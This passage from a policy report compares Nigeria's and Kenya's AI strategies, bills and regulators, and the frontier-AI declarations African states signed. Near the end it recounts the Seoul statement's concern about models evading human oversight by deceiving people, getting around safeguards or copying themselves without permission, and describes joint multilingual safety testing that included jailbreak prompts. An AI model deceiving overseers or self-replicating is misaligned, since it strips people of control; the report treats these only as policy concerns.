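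The proposed national AI risk management framework is the most promising way to act on these mentions. Under the draft, it would set protocols for "identifying, assessing, and mitigating potential safety and security risks", a phrase broad enough to cover an AI agent that its operators can't stop. The ministry did not say who would write the framework or by when. According to the OECD's summary of the 2025 text, it covers economic, ethical, societal and technical risks, nearly the same four categories as the draft's figure. If the ministry also carries over the 25 factors, the framework will include existential risk and alignment, and whoever writes it will have to decide how to address them.

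Two other initiatives could have helped. The ministry promised a foresight study, but its description mentions only inequality, automation and job losses. The ministry also wanted to monitor AI trends continuously, which could include tracking what new models can do, but the stated purpose is to stop Nigeria from falling behind.

### Who is responsible, and who has legal powers

The strategy belongs to the communications ministry, which works through the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA). NCAIR is part of NITDA.

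| Body | Role | Legal power over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Communications ministry | Leads the strategy and directs its agencies | None over private developers under the strategy |
| NITDA | Carries out the ministry's IT policy | Clears federal purchases of AI systems |
| NCAIR | AI research, training and governance | None |
| AI Ethics Expert Group | Advice on ethics | None; still only planned in July 2026 |
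| Independent AI regulator | Check compliance, review uses of AI | None until a law creates it |
| Nigeria Data Protection Commission | Enforce data protection law | Yes, where AI processes personal data |

Buza and Taha describe **NCAIR** as the government's designated body for AI research, capacity building and governance. OECD's *National Centre for AI and Robotics* (2025) describes a narrower job, promoting research on emerging technologies and their practical use in areas of national interest. The centre has a digital fabrication laboratory and has published N-ATLAS, a government-backed language model for Nigerian languages. It has more technical knowledge than most Nigerian public bodies and would be a good place for a small team that studies other developers' models. But because it also develops and promotes AI, it would be poorly suited to evaluating its own products.

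**NITDA** has the most direct power. According to Buza and Taha, federal institutions have needed its approval since February 2025 to buy AI-enabled systems worth ₦10 million or more. That is about $7,500 at the exchange rate in the ministry's draft, low enough to cover almost any serious purchase. NITDA could make safety test results a condition of approval, as Rwanda could in its contracts with AI companies. But this check would not cover civil servants who paste official documents into free chatbots, because no purchase is involved.

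The **AI Ethics Expert Group** would bring together people from universities, industry, government and civil society to guide the writing and use of national ethical principles. The ministry called it a "National AI Ethics Commission" in the same line of the draft, which suggests that it had not decided between an advisory panel and a standing institution. It wanted the group to give independent advice and to oversee how developers and users apply AI. Oversight would require access to information, which the ministry gave the group no right to demand. The group would focus on fairness, accountability and privacy, so its members might never discuss a model that can design malware.

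The ministry gave chief risk officers no role. The title appears in the draft's list of abbreviations only because the World Economic Forum surveyed chief risk officers. Requiring every bank, power company and telecoms operator to name a senior person responsible for AI risk would have put NIST's Govern function into practice at little cost.

Most of the binding rules come from outside the strategy. A directive under the Nigeria Data Protection Act, in effect since September 2025, requires organisations that use AI on personal data to test tools in low-risk settings before deployment, monitor them afterwards, and stop using any whose risks they can't adequately reduce. This is the closest Nigerian rules come to requiring tests before release, and it is stricter than anything in the strategy. Like Rwanda's data protection law, though, it gives the authorities little power over the developer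 of a model that helps someone write malware.

Nigeria's cybercrime law would apply if someone used that malware to break into a company's network. The law covers public and private organisations, and a 2024 amendment shortened the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. The authorities would learn of an AI-assisted attack quickly, but Buza and Taha describe no duty to report whether the attackers used AI.

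Financial and telecoms regulators have gone further in their own sectors. The central bank's 2025 standards for anti-money-laundering systems require an independent check of AI models every year, covering accuracy, fairness, bias and any decline in performance over time. The Nigerian Communications Commission adopted a code that would require internet providers, from August 2026, to notify it before deploying AI that affects network management or customers. In July the communications ministry told regulators to keep existing arrangements on internet platforms and other cross-cutting digital issues until it had written a single national framework. Buza and Taha could not tell whether this would delay the code. If it does, the ministry leading the AI strategy will have delayed one of the few rules that require notice before AI goes into use.

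### The bills and the National AI Trust

The independent regulator needs a statute, and the National Assembly has had several proposals for one.

- **House Bill 1810**, introduced in October 2024, would create a National AI Regulatory Authority. It merges four proposals, including one for an institute of AI and robotics, and is probably the product of the consolidation that IAPP dates to December 2024.
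- **Senate Bill 731**, from February 2025, would create a National AI Commission as a separate regulator.
- **House Bill 2567**, from October 2025, would set rules for developing, deploying and governing AI ethically.
- **Narrower bills** deal with AI in health care and with digital copies of performers' voices and likenesses.

The bills were all still under discussion in July 2026. The two chambers were considering differently named regulators, in addition to the one in the ministry's strategy, and somebody will have to merge these plans or choose between them. Buza and Taha also note that the full texts of the bills are not public, so nobody outside the Assembly can check whether the proposed authority could demand a model from its developer, order a test or stop a release. The descriptions mention ethics, standards and coordination, which is little evidence either way about whether it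 would have those powers.

The **National AI Trust** already exists, at least formally. According to the OECD's entry, its members will be ten AI experts and the ministers responsible for communications and science, and its mandate is to mobilise resources, provide oversight and guide AI development. Sources are inconsistent about when the government set it up. Buza and Taha date it to February 2025. NCAIR lists it, without a date, among the achievements of the two years to April 2026, and the OECD entry describes its membership in the future tense.

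Whatever its founding date, the Trust looks more like an investment board than a safety body. NCAIR put it in the review's chapter on infrastructure and investment, next to data centres and start-up funds, and described its job as strategic guidance on AI development, investment and responsible adoption. The experts could raise frontier risk directly with two ministers, which is more access than most advisers get, but the Trust would oversee the same investments it is supposed to attract.

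### The criticism and the government's answer

The complaint that Nigeria's AI ambitions have moved faster than its oversight rests mostly on comparing what the government has finished with what it hasn't. By April 2026, according to NCAIR's review, AI training schemes had reached more than 700,000 people, investors had committed over $1.85 billion, and more than 120 AI start-ups were active. The government had released N-ATLAS and introduced its assistant for civil servants. The review does not mention the AI Ethics Expert Group, the independent regulator or the national risk management framework. NITDA's code of practice for AI, which covers fairness, accountability, human dignity and protection from abuse, was still a draft.

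The ministry had planned an ethics assessment for AI projects before deployment, but the government then deployed its own systems without the group that was meant to guide the ethics work. A language model for Yoruba and Hausa speakers is far from the frontier and probably can't do large-scale harm. Still, a government that skips the ethics step with a low-risk model will find it harder to insist on it with a dangerous one.

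An independent group and two state governments have started work in this area. The group published a Nigerian Ethical AI Framework, which a newspaper article linked by NCAIR presents as a response to gaps in the national strategy. Lagos State offers organisations a platform for assessing their own AI systems, and Sokoto State has an AI advisory council, although its purpose is to guide adoption. *Making AI Accountable Data Protection Pathways In Nigeria's National AI Strategy* (Izuogu, 2026) treats data protection as a route to accountability. The ministry lists Izuogu, a lawyer, among the strategy's contributors, so the paper is not a hostile reading of it.

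The strategy's funding has also drawn criticism. Folake Balogun, a journalist at the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay, cited a 2025 report on African AI policy that praised the strategy's implementation, including its multilingual models, but found its committed financing inadequate. This criticism doesn't concern safety directly, but an ethics panel or a risk framework has no obvious sponsor except the state, whereas Microsoft and Google support training and private investors fund data centres.

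The government has not directly answered the point about oversight. The closest it has come is a message from the communications minister, Bosun Tijani, at the front of the review. He calls the strategy a living framework that was never meant to "sit as a static policy document", and says it is valuable because it gives everyone a common direction. He admits that not every achievement in the review is due to the strategy, that Nigeria is at an early stage, and that the next phase needs "stronger execution". He names policy as one of four foundations for AI, along with infrastructure, talent and data.

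The review's contents offer a better defence. A regulator without trained staff would achieve little, and Nigeria has been training some. With Microsoft's support, Data Science Nigeria gave the data protection commission's staff courses on AI governance. The training is useful, though Microsoft's involvement is slightly awkward because the commission may one day have to investigate the company. The government can also say that its data protection and procurement rules are already binding, while South Africa has neither an AI policy nor an AI law in force.

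That defence works for ordinary harms but not for the delays. Appointing a dozen experts to a panel costs very little, yet almost two years after the draft the ministry hadn't done it. The defence also doesn't cover advanced AI, where existing laws are weakest and the ministry's own list of dangers is longest. The review can't settle the matter, because Ajala and Adekanmbi, who led the work on the review, also helped to write the strategy. The OECD recorded in April 2026 that nobody had yet evaluated the strategy but that the government planned to. The evaluators could begin by asking which ministry or agency is responsible for each of the 25 risk factors.

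## Kenya: the AI Strategy 2025–2030

Kenya's ministry did not mention existential risk or alignment in its analysis of AI's dangers, but it assigned a project and a future task force to cyberattacks on critical sectors, which can amount to large-scale misuse. Nigeria's ministry, by contrast, named both but planned nothing to deal with either.

### How the ministry wrote it

The Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy released a draft, *Kenya National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025*, for public validation in January 2025 and launched the final *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* in March. The first *International AI Safety Report* came out in the same month as the draft, so the drafters had less time to use it than the March launch suggests. CIPIT, in *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030*, counts Kenya as the sixteenth African country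 with a national AI strategy.

FAIR Forward, the German programme that had supported Rwanda's policy, gave technical advice throughout, according to BMZ Digital.Global. The ministry also thanked the European Union, the British foreign office and the Canadian funder IDRC for their support.

The drafters interviewed officials and donors, ran focus groups with companies, universities and civil society, held town halls around the country and posted an online survey that drew answers from 17 of Kenya's 47 counties. They also sorted groups by interest and influence, and marked developers, researchers and investors as those that "must be involved". They rated regulators, including the data protection commissioner, the central bank and the national cybercrime committee, as influential but not very interested, and planned only to keep them informed. The regulators therefore probably had less say than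 the companies they might later regulate.

The strategy has three pillars (digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation) and four enablers (governance, talent, investment, and ethics and inclusion). The ministry divided these seven themes into 27 sub-themes, two of which deal directly with security or safety: "cybersecurity infrastructure" and "AI risk and safety frameworks".

### The eight concerns

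The ministry set out to address eight "key AI concerns" of Kenya's citizens.

| Concern | What the ministry described |
|---|---|
| Labour disruption | Automation of jobs in manufacturing, farming and services, when many young people already can't find work |
| Digital divide | Benefits that reach only a small part of the population |
| Data sovereignty and privacy | Misuse of personal data, and "data colonialism" by big technology companies |
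| Ethics, human rights and public trust | Bias, discrimination and surveillance |
| Regulatory preparedness | Laws that can't keep up with AI |
| Local innovation and competitiveness | Kenyans as mere consumers of AI, and talented people leaving the country |
| Public services | Biased or unequal delivery |
| Sustainable development | The energy that large models and data centres use |

Most of these are familiar problems of jobs, bias and privacy, and none is a hazard of advanced AI. The concern about local innovation is mainly that Kenya will get too little AI. The entry on regulation comes closest to an advanced-AI hazard, because the ministry warned that AI might develop faster than the state's ability to govern it, "leading to potential misuse and harm". A regulator that falls behind could miss either a biased lending app or a model that helps build a pathogen, but the ministry did not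 say which harms it meant.

The list seems a fair account of what people told the drafters. Participants at every town hall worried about misinformation, privacy and AI's effect on critical thinking and creativity. Focus groups warned against overregulation, and survey respondents were divided on whether to regulate early or let the technology develop first. The ministry's summaries of these sessions include no worries about pathogens or AI agents that escape their operators. Few people come to a town hall to discuss a rare disaster that has never happened, so a government that wants to plan for such disasters has to ask specialists.

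### Where danger appears

The ministry mentioned misuse most clearly in the introduction, where it promised to prioritise frameworks that protect against "automated cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns, or unauthorised surveillance". Disinformation and surveillance damage politics and rights but do not count as large-scale misuse. Automated cyberattacks could, but the introduction doesn't connect them to critical infrastructure or large-scale harm, so on this passage alone they count as ordinary cybercrime.

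The ministry returned to the subject in its list of challenges, under "Cybersecurity and mis/disinformation". It wrote that attackers already use AI for automated phishing and sophisticated hacking, and that Kenya faces similar risks as its digital systems grow. It added that the country's reliance on foreign data centres may expose it to attacks from across its borders. The other half of the entry is about deepfakes. The ministry admitted that Kenya's rules on both subjects were still evolving and left gaps.

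In the same list of challenges, the ministry feared a "loss of control over critical AI data", because Kenyans' data sits largely in foreign data centres. The phrase does not refer here to an AI agent escaping its operator's supervision, so a keyword search for "loss of control" would return a false match. The remedies for the ministry's concern, local storage and better contracts, would not help anyone stop such an agent.

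The words "catastrophic" and "existential" do not appear in the chapters that analyse AI's risks and set out the seven themes, and those chapters contain nothing on biological misuse or autonomous weapons. "Frontier" appears in them once, in reference to models that handle images and sound as well as text. The ministry noted that the leading countries' AI was improving quickly, but discussed this mainly as a problem of competitiveness, because the technological gap might widen.

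One of the ministry's reasons for having a strategy was to protect Kenya from the "negative impacts of externally developed AI solutions" by building local ones. Local systems can help when a foreign health chatbot misunderstands Kenyan patients, since a Kenyan company can build a better one and hospitals can switch to it. They do much less against misuse, because a criminal group in another country can use a foreign model against a Kenyan bank whichever model the bank itself has chosen.

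### The British approach and the Bletchley Declaration

The strategy touches on the international debate about frontier AI only in its survey of foreign policy. The ministry described Britain's approach as "more safety-based" than others and said that the 2023 summit had advanced the creation of AI safety institutes and brought commitments from technology companies. It summarised the Bletchley Declaration as a call to identify AI risks and use them to inform risk-based policy. Elsewhere it cited the declaration as an example of international cooperation, alongside the G7's guiding principles for AI developers.

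The summary is accurate but too general to show what the declaration was about. It omits frontier models and the kinds of harm the signatories feared. Neither passage mentions that Kenya had signed the declaration, so a Kenyan official might think they describe only other countries' commitments.

The ministry reported that, according to the 2023 Global Index on Responsible AI, only 38 of 138 countries had taken steps on the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI systems. The ministry did not say there whether Kenya was one of the 38.

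### AI safety for the Global South

The most direct request for work on safety came from the interviews, in which several respondents said that Kenya needed platforms for testing AI. The drafters also recorded a need "to define AI safety in the context of the Global South", to set principles for safe AI in Kenya and to clarify who is accountable for decisions that AI systems make.

The glossary in the final text defines twelve terms, including edge computing and retrieval-augmented generation (a method that lets a language model look facts up before it answers), but not AI safety. The guiding principles mention safety once, in a list of values with privacy, fairness, security and respect for human autonomy. The ministry came closest to defining it in the governance theme, where it wrote that safety frameworks would produce trustworthy systems that "operate securely and ethically".

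The strategy does adapt a related idea, responsible AI, to African conditions. In a passage on how the drafters grouped stakeholders, it defines responsible AI as addressing unequal power and unequal information so that the technology benefits everyone involved. This definition would apply to a foreign company that pays Kenyans poorly to label its training data, a problem the interviewees also raised. It doesn't help with a model whose capabilities make it dangerous, even if everyone involved in building it was treated fairly.

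A definition suited to Kenya could have covered practical questions such as whether safeguards tested in English still work when a user writes in Swahili, how fast the Kenyan government could reach a developer with no office in the country, and what a small state would need to know about a new model before its hospitals and banks began to depend on it. These questions concern frontier AI, and richer countries have less reason to ask some of them. The drafters' interviewees had given them a mandate to address these questions.

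### What the ministry promised, and who is to deliver it

The ministry explained in one sentence that **AI risk and safety frameworks** are to ensure that Kenya "develops trustworthy AI systems" and to minimise potential harms. Read literally, this covers AI that Kenyans build, such as an app that detects crop disease, but not foreign general-purpose models that Kenyans use. A broader reading is possible, because the glossary defines AI governance as covering both the development and the deployment of AI. The ministry also wanted oversight mechanisms that change as the technology changes. In its description of the theme, the ministry didn't specify who would write the frameworks or which risks they would have to include.

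The promise on cybersecurity is more specific. One flagship project is a task force on AI threats, drawn from several sectors, inside a "proposed National Cybersecurity Operation Centre". Another would build systems to detect and respond to AI-specific threats "across critical sectors". Covering critical sectors takes the strategy beyond ordinary cybercrime, since an attack on one can hurt a large part of the population at once.

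Judged on the strategy's analysis, themes and cybersecurity projects, the three levels come out as follows.

| Hazard | Mention | Commitment | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Automated attacks, phishing and hacking | Detection and response in critical sectors | A task force in a centre that was itself only proposed |
| Loss of control | None, except over data | None specific | None |
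| Biological misuse | None | None | None |
| Highly capable general-purpose models | Indirect, through the summary of British policy | Possibly, under the risk and safety frameworks | None in the description of the theme |

The top row is the most complete entry for any advanced-AI hazard in the four national documents, but it is weak on powers, deadlines and money. For each theme, the ministry tabulated objectives, flagship projects, expected outcomes and indicators, but not lead bodies, dates or costs. Rwanda's plan had included lead bodies and dates. Kenya's ministry did set some dates in its project descriptions, such as five years for three AI-capable data centres and a national semiconductor factory, but it set none for the task force.

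The indicator for the cybersecurity work is a "100% pass rate on cybersecurity audits" and the resolution of detected threats. Officials can reach a perfect pass rate by making the audits easy, and undetected threats do not count against them. A better measure would be how long a power company or bank takes to recover from a simulated AI-assisted attack.

Suppose attackers use AI agents to find a flaw in a mobile-money service and stop payments across Kenya for two days. Once the attack had begun, the detection systems might catch the intrusion, and the task force could bring together the operator, the central bank and the police. To prepare beforehand, the task force would need to know what the newest models can do, and the people who measure this are mostly at AI companies and foreign safety institutes. The ministry did not arrange for the task force to receive this information, although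 Kenya belongs to the international network of those institutes and could ask for it.

The strategy also includes a second AI task force, for data governance, within the proposed coordination committee of a Data Governance Office. The International Science Council describes a proposed "AI Task Force" that would help oversee the whole strategy, and noted in February 2026 that the timeline was still undecided. Only the task force in the cybersecurity centre has a duty to respond to attacks.

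The strategy's funding is a bigger problem than its deadlines. Capital FM's *Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?* put the estimated cost at about Sh152 billion (more than $1 billion) over five years, many times the cost of Rwanda's policy. In November 2026, the ministry told MPs that the 2026/27 budget contained no money specifically for AI development, regulation or implementation, and that it would approach the National Treasury and development partners, according to The Standard's *AI budget gap raises election preparedness fears*. Officials could probably start the task force without a dedicated budget line, because its members would already have government jobs, but detection systems across critical sectors would require money for the systems and for staff to monitor them.

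### The wrong continental strategy

Much of the ministry's account of the AU's strategy describes a different document. The ministry says the AU calls for certification bodies to "assess and benchmark" AI applications, for testing and validation before AI is deployed, for regulatory approval of applications, and for national AI councils.

The text the Executive Council adopted supports this account only on validating AI tools for schools and, loosely, on the councils. The account's combination of points is much closer to the early 2024 draft by AUDA-NEPAD, the AU's development agency.

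In the same passage, the ministry wrote that only Egypt, Rwanda and Mauritius had public national AI plans, but Nigeria's draft and South Africa's framework had both been public since August 2024. Most likely this happened because somebody wrote the passage from early 2024 sources and later added that the AU had endorsed its strategy, without checking the endorsed text. The published list of limitations also still contains a note telling the authors to expand a definition, which is another sign of hurried editing.

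The mistake makes the AU look stricter than it is. The ministry said that the AU wants regulators to scrutinise and approve AI before use, which would be a considerable safeguard if any African government applied it to general-purpose models. It also said that the AU encourages states with AI policies to align with its strategy. None of Kenya's 27 sub-themes is about certification or approval before use, so on this point the ministry did not obviously follow even the strategy it thought the AU had adopted. Officials could still add certification and approval under legal and regulatory frameworks.

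### The standards code and the data protection guidance

Kenya had no law specifically on AI when the ministry finished the strategy. According to the strategy, the Kenya Bureau of Standards had released a draft code of practice for AI on 8 April 2024 to protect citizens' rights during the development of AI systems. The ministry expected the code to help organisations once the government had finalised it and published it as a legal notice. In August 2026 Capital FM listed "voluntary industry standards" among Kenya's AI rules. If these include the finished code, organisations are probably still not required to follow it.

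The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, which has legal powers, issued draft guidance in July 2026 on how the Data Protection Act applies throughout the life of an AI system, from the collection of personal data to breaches. The guidance covers profiling, bias, transparency and vulnerable people. Like the data laws of Rwanda and Nigeria, it would do little about misuse that involves no personal data. The Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act, which the ministry counts among Kenya's foundations for AI, is better suited to such misuse, but it deals with the attacker rather than the company whose model the attacker used.

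### The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026

The first attempt at an AI law came from outside government in 2023, when the Robotics Society of Kenya petitioned parliament for a bill requiring people and companies in robotics and AI to register. Technology experts objected that this would stifle innovation, and the bill never got beyond a draft, according to Orembo's *What Kenya's AI Bill Gets Wrong About Political Expression* (2026).

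Karen Nyamu, a nominated senator, sponsored a more ambitious bill, the Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, which had its first reading in the Senate on 2 April. On 6 February, the High Court had issued an order in response to a petition arguing that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened privacy and equality. The bill would create three bodies.

| Body | Task |
|---|---|
| Office of the AI Commissioner | Register and audit AI systems, investigate complaints, impose penalties |
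| AI Authority | Set standards and run sandboxes |
| Advisory committee | Advise the government on trends and emerging risks |

The bill sorts AI into four tiers. According to HapaKenya's *A summary of the Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would ban uses such as social scoring by governments and subliminal manipulation. High-risk systems, including those in health care, law enforcement and essential infrastructure, would need registration, an annual impact assessment and human oversight. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to Sh5 million or a percentage of its turnover. Some offences, chiefly those involving harmful deepfakes, would carry up to two years in prison.

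The published summaries describe no rules for general-purpose models, no tests for dangerous abilities and no duty to report accidents. But iAfrica's *Kenya's Senate Debates AI Bill That Would Criminalize Deepfakes* reports that the commissioner could require companies to change how their algorithms work, a strong power that could matter for advanced AI. None of the bodies proposed in Rwanda's policy or Nigeria's strategy would have a comparable power. It is unclear whether the commissioner could make a developer in California comply. A penalty of Sh5 million, roughly $40,000, would not persuade one, though it could easily close a Kenyan start-up.

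Critics emphasized that imbalance. HapaKenya's *Kenya’s proposed AI Bill is a threat to innovation and freedom* (2026) collected the main complaints in March. Critics said the threat of prison would frighten young developers, while large foreign companies could absorb the cost. They said the bill did not define harm or defamation clearly, so the authorities could use it against satire. They also argued that its three new bodies would overlap with the data protection commissioner and the Communications Authority, and that Kenyan companies building on foreign models might be unable to produce the audit trails the bill requires.

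The last complaint deserves more attention than it got. A Kenyan clinic's software supplier cannot inspect the training of a model it rents from abroad, so a duty to audit would fall on the company that knows least about the model. Exempting the supplier would leave nobody responsible. A workable law would have to divide the duty, with the supplier testing its own product and the foreign developer handing over test results as a condition of selling in Kenya. Kenya's modest market would make it hard to enforce the developer's duty alone, which is a good reason to act with other African states.

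There was also a dispute about whether the bill or the national AI policy should come first. Orembo argued that the bill had arrived while the ministry and KICTANet, a Kenyan technology policy network, were still consulting on the policy, and that it might reflect neither that process nor the 2025 strategy. KICTANet said that parliament should not rush to pass the bill in its current form. KICTANet has a stake as the ministry's lead partner on the rival policy, but the concern about two competing systems of oversight is reasonable. Nyamu replied that "we can't be consumers of AI without regulating it", as quoted by Capital FM.

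The Senate's technology committee sided with the critics, finding the penalties too harsh and the compliance rules too heavy for a young sector, according to Ngugi (2026) in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*. Ngugi accepted the concern about small companies but pointed out that the rejection left the original gap open. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, reported that the committee tabled its report on 7 October and recommended that the Senate wait for the national policy. The Senate still listed the bill for second reading on 26 November, and had published no outcome by 1 December.

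The committee's case is strong for a three-person start-up with an app for farmers but weaker for a system that controls a water supply, where the public may want a heavy compliance burden. Senators could have lowered the fines, removed the prison terms for administrative failures and kept the rules for essential infrastructure. Waiting for the policy delays those rules too.

### The national policy and the law planned for 2027

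The 2025 strategy listed a national AI policy among its first milestones. Work on the policy began with a workshop late that year, and Britain's High Commission in Nairobi is paying for the process. iAfrica's *Kenya Launches AI, Emerging Technologies Committee to Draft National Policy* lists AI safety among the drafting committee's areas of expertise, along with ethics, data governance and infrastructure. This is a more promising start on safety than the strategy made, which only recorded that interviewees wanted safety defined.

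The committee aimed to finish by June 2026, but on 21 July the ministry published a draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies Policy and gave the public two weeks to comment, according to Kahawatungu's *Govt Invites Public Submissions on AI and Emerging Technologies Policy* (2026). South Africans had sixty days to comment on their country's draft. William Kabogo, the Cabinet Secretary responsible for technology, urged Kenyans to comment and said their ideas would influence how the country governs AI, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

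The draft policy proposes a council and would require that people be told when they are dealing directly with an AI system. If the Senate also passed Nyamu's bill, Kenya could have the ministry's structures and three new bodies in addition to its existing regulators. Daniel Omwoyo, an IT expert quoted by Capital FM, said businesses would want to know which systems count as high-risk, what documents they need before deployment and how any new body would work with the data protection commissioner. A bank preparing for AI-assisted fraud or a more serious threat has the same questions.

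In November John Tanui, the principal secretary who runs the ministry's technology department, told MPs that under a new timetable the policy would go to Cabinet by December 2026, and work on a government AI bill would begin with the Attorney-General's office in January 2027. Kahawatungu's *Kenya Plans AI Law in 2027 as MPs Raise Concerns Over Misinformation* lists what the bill would address: accountability, transparency, discrimination in automated decisions, human oversight and the protection of personal information. Human oversight is the only one of the five related to loss of control, and given the other four, it probably means having a person review individual decisions, such as a refused loan.

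MPs spent much of that hearing on fake images and videos. Kenya holds a general election in 2027, and committee member Mohamed Tubi said that fabricated images were already targeting politicians. The members asked for monitoring in all 47 counties and easier ways to report abuse. Tanui replied that the ministry was working with the electoral commission, the Communications Authority and the police to detect manipulated content, and was asking technology platforms to help remove it.

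The threat to the election is real and close, so MPs have good reason to put it first. But they will be drafting the country's first AI law while focused on deepfakes, and the law may last much longer than the campaign. The wider evidence has reached the Kenyan press, where Kimaiyo's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* set the country's policy work beside the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. The simplest way to bring that evidence into the law would be to require the task force on AI threats to report to parliament each year on what the newest models can do and which Kenyan services are exposed.

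## What the four governments have signed on frontier AI elsewhere

Kenya's strategy summarises the Bletchley Declaration without mentioning that Kenya signed it. Nigeria and Rwanda also signed it, and all three governments endorsed a more specific statement in Seoul six months later. Both texts deal directly with hazards that the national documents mostly leave out. The table shows who is officially listed for each of the five main declarations since 2023.

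| Text | Kenya | Nigeria | Rwanda | South Africa | African Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (Commission) |
| Africa Declaration on AI, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

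South Africa and the AU are missing from the two most substantial texts on frontier AI, but that doesn't mean they refused to sign. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists "the countries represented", so it records who attended the summit. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African states on it, as Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with 'The Bletchley Declaration'* pointed out. It is less clear why Nigeria and South Africa are absent from the New Delhi list, which had 92 countries and organisations, including twelve African states, by the end of May 2026.

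### What the signatories agreed to

At Bletchley Park, the governments agreed that the most capable general-purpose models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. They were concerned about misuse and problems of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop risk-based policies at home, including tools for safety testing and public bodies with the relevant skills. They also accepted that approaches might differ with national circumstances, so a government could claim that almost any risk-based AI policy meets the commitment.

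Ministers were more precise in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which covers both large-scale misuse and loss of control. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around safeguards, or copying itself without permission.

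The ministers also recognised a role for governments in managing the risks of frontier models commercially or publicly available in their countries. This applies to Nigeria as well as the United States, because Nigerians use American chatbots. The ministers' promise to promote outside evaluations commits the African signatories to less, since it covers only models developed in a signatory's own jurisdiction. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

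The Paris statement, from the AI Action Summit (2025), contains no thresholds. In it, 58 countries, the European Union and the AU Commission praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. On risk, they promised only to keep addressing threats to information integrity and to continue work on transparency. They also acknowledged the AU's continental strategy, which contains little on frontier risk either. The French presidency's version of the statement, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), lists Kenya and Nigeria among nine founding members of a platform for public-interest AI, which supports shared data, models and computing power.

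The Africa Declaration came out of a summit in Kigali less than two months later. C4IR Rwanda's *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025* (2025) gives the summit's theme as economic opportunity for Africa's workforce, and the declaration follows it closely. Fifty-two of the AU's 55 member states signed, along with the AU and Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments that works on digital policy. In the Global AI Summit on Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they promised training, shared data, computing infrastructure, a $60 billion Africa AI Fund and national policies aligned with the continental strategy.

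The preamble to the Africa Declaration refers to the "foundational outcomes" of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. South Africa and the AU thereby acknowledged two texts they had not signed, though this created no new duty. The declaration's commitments do not cover large-scale misuse or loss of control, but the signatories called for safeguards to prevent harm. They also endorsed an African AI Scientific Panel to promote research on AI's risks, opportunities and socio-economic effects in Africa. The panel could study frontier risk if its members chose to. The signatories also endorsed an Africa AI Council, whose job is mainly to shape Africa's place in the global AI economy.

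Frontier risk had nearly vanished from the declarations by the time of the Indian summit. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026). Its section on trust recognises the importance of secure AI systems and industry-led voluntary measures. Earlier that month the High Commission of India, Nairobi (2026) had listed "Safe and Trusted AI" among the summit's seven themes, but the declaration's heading is "Secure and Trusted AI". *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the summit as a shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits, but the hazards were no longer only theoretical, since criminals were already using general-purpose AI in attacks.

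None of the five texts is legally binding. The New Delhi signatories described their guidelines and principles as voluntary and non-binding. The other texts use verbs such as "resolve", "recognise" and "plan", and set up no inspections or penalties. The commitments can still be useful in domestic politics. For example, a Kenyan senator could quote the Seoul statement and ask which ministry is managing the risks of the frontier models that Kenyans already use.

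### Kenya in the network of AI safety institutes

Besides signing declarations, Kenya helped launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 and was its only African member, according to the Kenya Daily Monitor's *Kenya Leads Africa's Participation in The International AI Safety Network Launch* (2024). The other founders were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The network built on the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which ten countries and the European Union had agreed that May. No African government took part in that agreement, so Kenya joined in the six months before the launch.

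Kenya could join the network without its own AI safety institute because the network also admits government-mandated offices that work on safety and evaluation. Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy for technology, represented the country at the launch, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

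The main practical work of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes is joint testing, in which members examine the same models and compare methods. In a pilot, the network tested one model on two evaluation platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and discussed how differences in method affected the results. Such differences matter because two institutes can reach different conclusions about the same model if one phrases its questions differently or marks the answers more strictly. The published lessons were mostly about how to run such tests together.

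The second exercise was more directly useful to Kenya. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and Kenya took part with Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France and South Korea (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). It aimed to find out whether the language of a test changes its results (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025).

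The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages, including Swahili, and gave them to two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. An AI system and human reviewers judged the answers, which let the testers check whether the AI's judgments were reliable.

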